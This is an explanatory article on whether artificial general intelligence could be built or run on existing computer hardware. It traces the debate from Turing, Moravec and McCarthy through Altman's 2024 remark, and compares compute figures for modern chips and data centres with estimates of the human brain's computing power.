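# Could AGI be built on current hardware? Ideas versus computing power as the bottleneck

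## What does it mean to say that current hardware would be enough?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers disagree about what it would take to build one. Some think existing computers are already powerful enough, but that we don't yet know how to program or train them to do it. Others think known methods will work, given enough computing power and data. Researchers were already arguing about this in 1976, and the argument is hard to follow partly because the two sides can use the same sentence to mean different things.

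On 31 October 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and several colleagues took questions from Reddit users (AIwire, 2024). One user asked whether AGI was "achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different". Altman's whole answer was, "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

The mildest reading of Altman's remark is that AGI needs no new kind of hardware, such as quantum computers or circuits built like nerve cells. This fits the user's question, which contrasted known hardware with something entirely different. On this reading, AGI might still need a hundred times as many chips, so the remark is compatible with a $7 trillion plan linked to Altman for 36 semiconductor plants and more data centres. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* presented the two as though they were in tension. A bolder reading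 is that the chips that existed in October 2024 were already enough. Altman also did not say whether OpenAI could train an AGI on such hardware or only run one, or whether OpenAI already knew how. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called the remark "bold but largely meaningless". That seems a little harsh, since Altman did answer the user's question, but the answer settles very little until someone defines the terms.

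### AGI, compute and training

The hardware needed for AGI may depend on how AGI is defined. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan defined it as AI that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, so it requires capable robots as well as capable AI. The definition at the top of this page, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks, does not require robots.

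Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day if it ran without pauses.

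Nearly all the systems at issue today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The computer turns an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer, which repeats the process. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). At the start of training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The computer takes a stretch of real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and calculates the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the right token a low probability. Backpropagation then calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or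 lower the loss. The computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow this "pretraining" with fine-tuning on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

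The compute needed for pretraining is easy to approximate. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N weights takes roughly 2N FLOP per token. Backpropagation adds about 4N more, so training on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their weights on any one token, and N then means the weights in use.) A model with 100 billion weights would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, but only 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token afterwards. It would have to produce 30 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

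"Enough hardware" could mean enough compute to run an AGI or enough to train one, and the two amounts differ enormously. Comparisons with the human brain bear most directly on running compute. There is also research compute, which a lab uses for experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half for research and training and half for serving users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore have enough chips to train an AGI if it knew how, but too few to run the experiments needed to find out how.

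### Three claims that people run together

Hardware sufficiency is the claim that existing computers could run or train an AGI if we knew the right design. A person can believe this without having an opinion about how close anyone is to finding that design.

The claim that ideas are the bottleneck is a different one, about what holds progress back. It implies that running known methods on more chips will not lead to AGI. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from about 2023, makes a strong version of this claim, predicting that the main limit from then on would be researchers' time to think up, design and run experiments, and that shortages of compute or data would not matter much. The post accepts that hardware mattered until recently. It says that before about 2019 researchers used so little compute that many good ideas could not have worked, and that ideas became the bottleneck only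 after compute use passed that level. One commenter disagreed, replying that the bottleneck would be hardware, "as it has always been".

Another claim is that known methods plus scale and data are sufficient. Its supporters cite scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Irpan describes two hypotheses. The first is that "scaling is enough for AGI", with the engineering problems of ever larger models solved along the way. The second is that scaling will reach its limits before AGI, and the field will need ideas very different from current methods, which will take a while to find.

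Hardware sufficiency fits with either of Irpan's hypotheses, and so does its denial:

| | Ideas are the bottleneck | Known methods plus scale and data suffice |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing hardware is sufficient** | Someone finds a new design, and it works in a data centre that already stands. | A lab trains AGI by known methods in a data centre that already stands. |
| **Existing hardware is not sufficient** | AGI needs a new design and also more or better chips. | Known methods work, but only after companies build much more hardware. |

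Suppose a lab trained an AGI next year in an existing data centre by enlarging the present kind of model. That would prove that current hardware is enough, but it would also be strong evidence against the view that ideas were the bottleneck. People who cite Altman's remark in support of that view overlook this possibility. Altman headed a company that was scaling up its models, so he quite possibly had the top right-hand cell in mind.

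The claim that current hardware is enough is also easier to prove than to refute. Building AGI on a given machine once would prove it, but failing to do so refutes very little, because nobody may have thought of the right program yet. A sceptic would have to show that every possible design needs more hardware. Supporters of the claim about known methods can instead blame failure on too little hardware, and can always say that the next data centre will be enough.

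The columns of the table are less distinct than they look. Irpan points out that compute and ideas are not independent, because new ideas let researchers use hardware better and more hardware lets them try more ideas. Irpan nonetheless estimated how much of the progress towards AGI comes from compute rather than better algorithms, while calling the split a horrid simplification. The estimate was half in 2015, as a guess, then 65% in 2020 and about 80% by 2024. These are one researcher's impressions, and it is unclear what a percentage means when each factor multiplies the other. It is also unclear what counts as a known method. Irpan recalls that fine-tuning on examples of instructions let a model with under 2 billion weights outperform an untuned one with 175 billion, and credits that finding with making ChatGPT possible on the hardware of the time. Whether people call this engineering or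 a new idea will depend on whether they think scale is enough or ideas are scarce. A fair amount of the disagreement is about how large an improvement has to be before it counts as more than a detail of scaling.

### How much hardware is "current hardware"?

"Current hardware" can mean anything from one consumer graphics card to every AI chip on Earth. AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that works well for AI, by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These are theoretical speeds, and actual performance can differ considerably.

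The last column below shows how long each rung would take, at full rated speed, to do as many operations as were used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data lists that training run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest of any with an estimate. Many of the newest models have no estimate, so larger runs may exist.

| What "current hardware" might mean | Operations per second (8-bit) | H100-equivalents | Time to match GPT-6 Astra's training |
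|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | about 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 | 35,000 years |
| One data-centre chip (Nvidia Blackwell) | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | 6,000 years |
| The largest AI data centre (Colossus 2, late 2026) | about 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1.5 million | 4 days |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide (end of 2025) | about 3.2 × 10²² | 16 million | 8 hours |

The gaming card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The Blackwell figure is calculated from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which lists 110,000 such processors as equivalent to 278,000 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of its chips and other computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts, and the site would cost around $47 billion at the organisation's standard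 rate of $38 billion a gigawatt. Probably no one could devote all of it to one training run, because three companies share the site and Epoch AI cautions that the buildings of a data centre may not be networked together.

The worldwide figure comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI newsletter of May 2026, which estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The figure is already well out of date. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By extrapolation, if sales kept growing at that rate through 2026, the cumulative total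 would pass 50 million around the end of the year.

The meaning of "current hardware" changes every year. When Altman answered the question in October 2024, the largest site held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026 the record was nearly fifteen times that, and Epoch AI calculates that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Each doubling makes it easier to defend the claim that current hardware is enough, even if nobody learns anything new about intelligence. Without a date and an amount of hardware, the claim is nearly impossible to test. A reasonable person could be confident that the largest data centre of 2026 could train an AGI but find it absurd that one 2026 gaming card could run one, and both are versions of the claim that current hardware is enough.

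### Hardware overhang

If existing hardware far exceeds what the best possible design for AGI would need, there is what writers on AI call a hardware overhang, and a new idea could bring a sudden jump in capability. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described this possibility as a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They imagined that chips keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. When someone finally writes it, a great deal of cheap hardware is available, and the AI can be copied across it until there are more AIs than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it "hardware overhang" and gave it as one reason why the step from human-level AI to something far more capable might be quick.

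The size of the jump depends on how much compute an AGI needs to run. If it needed one H100 to work at human speed, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have run 16 million copies. If it needed 10,000 H100s, they could have run 1,600, about as many as the employees of a mid-sized company. The overhang argument is strongest if ideas are the bottleneck, because surplus compute builds up until someone finds the missing idea. If known methods plus scale are enough, some lab will probably train AGI about as soon as it can afford to, and little unused training capacity will have built up. Even then there would be a kind of overhang, because a cluster large enough to train a model can run many copies of it.

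The question matters for policy because governments can restrict chips much more easily than ideas. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. One Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, has about 81,000, compared with nearly 1.5 million at Colossus 2. If AGI requires a machine the size of Colossus 2, that gap is an obstacle. If a better design needs only a hundredth as much computing power, the Horinger site has about five times what the design needs, and export limits would do little to prevent China from building it. A lack of hardware wouldn't keep the design exclusive to the company that found it either. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading American developers total about 6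 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 10 million more were running elsewhere.

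## How did the disagreement begin?

The view that programming is the hard part goes back at least to 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

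In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes), at least against a blind man. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, so reaching 10⁹ required a hundredfold increase. He thought computers probably didn't need to be faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That comparison is incomplete, because billions of nerve cells work at once, while a computer then did roughly one thing at a time.

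Turing also estimated the labour of writing the program by hand. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to about 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the store. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it. Experimenters would try one program, see how well it learned, and then try another.

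Turing assumed that engineers would supply the storage that the computers of 1950 lacked. By the 1970s, some researchers went further and said that the machines they already had were enough.

### Moravec's case for raw power

One of those researchers was John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who worked at Stanford. His student Hans Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec came to think the opposite while trying to make computers see. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer carried out just under a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), where an instruction is a small step such as adding two numbers. Moravec found this hopelessly slow even for simple vision with two camera views.

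Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, gives a plausible explanation of why his colleagues felt differently. Early computers looked immensely powerful because they could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. But people are terrible at arithmetic, and use billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Computers looked weak next to people at seeing and moving, which animals have been refining for hundreds of millions of years. Researchers who worked on logic or games could therefore easily believe that the machine was big enough, while those who worked on vision watched a single image fill the memory and then waited hours for the analysis.

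In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) blamed a lack of computing power for much of AI's disappointing progress. He noted that octopuses, crows and dolphins evolved their intelligence separately, and took this as a sign that intelligence need not be so hard to build. He then compared the human nervous system with a PDP-10 computer, using both the work done by human vision and the rate at which neurons can switch on and off, and estimated that the nervous system was about a million times more powerful.

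Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. But an aircraft with too little power for its weight is very hard to design, and Moravec gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines as an example. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a roof shingle, and engineers can then learn about lift and turbulence by building poor aeroplanes and improving them.

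Moravec's essay is largely about how to get ideas, although the slogan makes it sound as though he thought they were unimportant. He thought researchers were spending years looking for methods that needed little computing power, sometimes with no evidence that such methods existed, because their machines could not run more demanding ones. With more power, they could run competing schemes, see which worked, and use the results to improve them. They would also have better tools for writing the next round of programs. He expected the early systems to be clumsy, but thought this process would eventually produce systems as efficient as any that theorists could design, and would do so sooner.

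He complained that many influential people in AI wanted the field to be like theoretical physics, where one finds the laws first and building things is then trivial. He mocked this approach by asking where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He also suspected that people kept quiet about the shortage of computing power because admitting it might cost them funding.

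### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is dated 29 May, less than three weeks later. He began by doubting Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence, but he was less sure about vision, where Moravec had his evidence.

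McCarthy then conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase. He could consistently believe that the PDP-10 was powerful enough and that the quickest way to find out what to run on it was to build a far more powerful computer. Whether a program exists is a separate question from how people are likely to find it. Mathematicians, for example, sometimes find a long proof of a theorem years before a short one, even though the short proof was possible all along.

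The concession removes most of the practical disagreement, because both men could favour buying faster computers. They still disagreed about how far known ideas would go on those computers. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions, which work by sheer quantity of calculation, were already known for most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false". If Moravec knew a brute-force method for vision, McCarthy argued, he could show that it worked by running it slowly on one picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything that human vision does with one picture. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

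I think this is a strong objection to the claim that the methods were already known, but a weak one to the claim that computing power would help people discover them. If each picture takes two days, a researcher gets through fewer than 200 a year, and a method that had to learn from a million pictures would need about 5,000 years.

McCarthy also objected to what he took to be Moravec's argument that AI should use neural nets because animals have them. He pointed out that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so engineers need not copy it. He added that he might have misunderstood Moravec, and he probably had, since Moravec was explaining why animals came to send signals through nerves as well as hormones. Moravec was not proposing that anyone build AI from artificial neural networks.

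### Thirty years at one MIPS

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) made the historical version of his argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claiming that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better hardware. Yet computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 while AI seemed to progress slowly. Moravec argues that AI researchers didn't benefit from the better hardware because they moved to cheaper machines as funding per project fell, and the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the fall in the prices of these machines, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

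After 1990 the computing power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs started to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters, while above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The 1976 essay had given reason to expect this kind of progress.

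The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER* (1998) that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed more computing power. These researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to help there. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power sets the pace of progress, one should fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest.

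Moravec tried this out with a simple model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million a year of computing each would have enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more power. This somewhat weakens the claim that hardware determines the rate of progress, because that is true only if enough people are making discoveries at the same time. He still firmly disagreed with McCarthy, writing that it was a "giant mistake" to expect full intelligence from "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", when most of what makes people clever is unconscious.

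Moravec's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. In 1976 he expected prices to fall a thousandfold within about ten years, so that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent power. By his later account, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990, roughly what he had calculated for a comparable machine in 1976. His estimate of the power required also rose, from about 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS, in the late 1990s.

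Moravec's later forecasts were much more accurate. In 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Nvidia's 2025 gaming card, the RTX 5090, can do about eight times as many operations a second, although the units are not strictly comparable. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls his similar 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate". It was accurate about the price of computing, but nobody has yet shown that such a card can do what a person can.

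### Chess, Go and image recognition

McCarthy had not changed his mind when he wrote in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007) that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. Those computers included the machines he and Moravec had argued about. He also held that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as people, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently.

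McCarthy's main example was chess. A conventional chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome it can force. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy saw this as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He compared competitive computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races, and expected that a better grasp of how people play would lead to programs that needed far less computation.

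Moravec thought chess had needed a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. He answered the charge that Deep Blue was calculating instead of understanding by saying that Kasparov may have been calculating even more, mostly without being aware of it. Moravec put Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He treated the match as support for that estimate because he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the numbers don't prove much. McCarthy's rule depends on people playing good chess with little computation, which McCarthy hadn't measured either.

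McCarthy wrote in 2007 that programs still played Go very badly. People divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each and then consider how they interact, and nobody had found a good way to make a program do this. He expected researchers to overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its neural networks, trained on human games and on games it played against itself, picked out promising moves and judged who was winning. This let it examine thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, which is the direction McCarthy had predicted. But the programmers got this improvement by training networks with far more computing power than any AI laboratory had in 1976, not by working out how people divide up a board and writing that into the program.

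Image recognition supports Moravec most clearly. Around 1980, a robot cart at Stanford that steered by stereo vision took five hours to cover 30 metres. Four decades later, extra computing power was still beating clever design. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) describes how Albanie spent months at Oxford working on carefully designed vision systems, only for a simple system with far more pretraining compute to beat them in early 2021. The result shocked Albanie, who now regards Moravec's 1976 essay as the origin of a "Compute Theory of Everything", which the computer scientist Rich Sutton restated in 2019 in "The Bitter Lesson". This is the account of one researcher who came to share Moravec's view, but it concerns a field Albanie knew well.

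Moravec was wrong about what kind of program the computing power would run. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that more specialised designs seemed much superior to neural nets for robots. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, he now says that AI is broadly on the track he predicted. But he admits that he expected programs made of separate, hand-coded modules. He did not foresee networks that develop their abilities from data, an approach closer to Turing's plan to teach a child program.

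This counts in favour of McCarthy's opening comment. A single H100 chip can do about two billion times as many operations a second as a PDP-10 could, yet nobody has reached human-level vision by running the hand-written programs of 1976 on faster chips. The field also needed new methods, and McCarthy was right not to take them for granted.

### The program nobody has found

McCarthy's other claim, that a good enough program would have worked on the computers of the 1970s, has not been refuted. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and modern vision systems show that programs using a lot of computing power work, but they are little evidence of how much is necessary. Any claim that existing hardware is enough is hard to refute, because every program the hardware could run must be ruled out. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, so the number of different things it could contain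 has nearly three million digits, far too many to try. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much calculation problems require, might provide a mathematical proof that none would work, but McCarthy noted in 2007 that it had contributed less to AI than people had hoped.

Memory is probably a better objection to McCarthy than speed. Patient users can wait for a slow computer, but its knowledge has to be stored somewhere, and Turing's estimate for a convincing conversation was about a hundred times the PDP-10's main memory. Even this objection isn't decisive, because disks and tapes could extend the storage. Nobody has written such a program in the fifty years since the exchange, but that is only moderate evidence that none is possible, because researchers have had little reason to look for one since faster machines became cheap.

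## Does today's hardware match the computing power of a human brain?

McCarthy couldn't measure how much computing general intelligence needs, because he had no generally intelligent program to measure. But there is one working example to study, the human brain. The case for current hardware often rests on an argument like this:

1. A human brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
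2. A computer could reproduce what a brain achieves in one second with some finite number of operations, N.
3. So a computer that does N operations a second could match a brain, if it had enough memory and someone programmed it rightly.
4. Existing computers can do N operations a second.

If all four statements are true, existing hardware could run an AGI. Training one is a separate question, since a brain does years of computing while it learns. Most of the dispute is about the size of N, which is hard to find because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge around is made of steel. Someone who studied the steel bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but still wouldn't know how many fewer would do. Similarly, a computer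 that exceeds N is fast enough, but a slower one might be too if its design were better than the brain's.

### Moravec's comparison with the eye

Moravec's method was to find a part of the brain whose job engineers could already program, count the operations their programs used, and scale up. In 1976 he used the whole visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points, and he assumed that the eye handles ten images a second. He guessed from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 image operations a second. A PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points, or 160 seconds for a million points. Keeping up with human vision would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to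 roughly 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

He also noticed that N depended partly on the programming. The job would take 10 to 100 times as many machines if the same methods were written in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language. If engineers took the PDP-10s apart and rebuilt the components for this one task, they would need far fewer.

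By 1998 Moravec had narrowed the comparison to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

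The scaling is the weakest step. Moravec's lower figure from the 1980s, 10¹³, came from scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), the factor would be 1,000 and the total 10¹². Carlsmith found that the factor could be anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

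Moravec probably also underestimated the retina. Carlsmith points out that it anticipates motion, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover all of it, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. That would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight, partly because the networks may be a very inefficient way to do what the retina does.

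Moravec admitted that his total allowed each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His estimate therefore applies only if someone already knows how to write such programs.

### Counting spikes

A more direct approach is to estimate how much signalling the brain does. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre to synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to send a spike of its own.

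The best-known estimate of this kind is in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its author, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation and now the chief executive of Anthropic. The calculation goes as follows:

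- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second.
- Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP covers a very simple model, and a hundred leaves some room for complications.
- Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Modelling whether each neuron fires might take another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, that also comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks modelling the changes involved in learning plausibly fits within the same range, though he is less sure of this. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals, to add little.

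Carlsmith checked this range against three other methods. One applied Moravec's method to the visual cortex. A neural network that sorts photographs into categories needed about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Carlsmith's middle guess was that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) and that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing as the network used. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but he calls the inputs "very made-up".

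Another method starts from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, a computer running on the same power could do no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A computation can in theory erase very few bits, so this isn't a strict ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

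The remaining method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith mentions two estimates based on it without vetting either. One is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and the other is at least 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

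The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Counting spikes estimates the computing power needed to imitate the brain's parts, while the photograph sorter estimates what is needed to do one of the brain's jobs in some other way. The energy calculation gives only an upper limit. The estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. One engineer, commenting on a blog post about these estimates, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8 × 10¹⁶. If each connection needs an update only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every ten seconds, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹². Neuroscientists can't yet settle such questions, because they have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

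### What the estimates mean in chips

Dividing these figures by a chip's 8-bit speed gives the number of chips needed to match them. Carlsmith's central figure comes to 10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 RTX 5090 gaming cards, or 10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵) = 1/5 of a Blackwell data-centre processor.

| Operations per second | Where the figure comes from | RTX 5090 cards | Blackwell processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 1/80 | 1/500 |
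| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's estimate of 1998 | 1/8 | 1/50 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 1.25 | 1/5 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 125 | 20 |
| 10²¹ | Level that Carlsmith thinks very probably enough | 1.25 million | 200,000 |

Colossus 2 has nearly three times the speed in the bottom row, so the biggest existing site very probably has the raw speed of a brain. On the central estimate, it has the speed of nearly three million brains. The claim about a single gaming card is much less certain. A card falls slightly short of the central estimate, and it falls short of the top of the main range by a factor of more than a hundred.

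Chips often run well below their peak speeds while they wait for data from memory. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, and he warned readers not to conclude from his estimates that any particular computer would be enough.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the boldest detailed case for cheap hardware in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He set a high bar for "human-level": doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But his estimate assumes that people have had roughly three years to make such a system efficient after learning how to build it.

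Byrnes began with Carlsmith's spike count and argued for the low end of each range, with 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate nearer to 0.1 spikes a second than to 1, and a single FLOP for each arriving spike. That gave him at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he called "a very conservative upper bound". He rated the RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about the same. (The 5090's rating in the table is ten times higher mostly because it counts operations on less precise numbers.)

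Byrnes considers the bound conservative because a computer doesn't have to imitate neurons to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce its behaviour perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which has a thousand times the clock speed. But looser imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes guessed that understanding the brain's learning methods and programming them sensibly would take about 100 times less computing power than simulating neurons, though he admitted that he gave no justification for the number.

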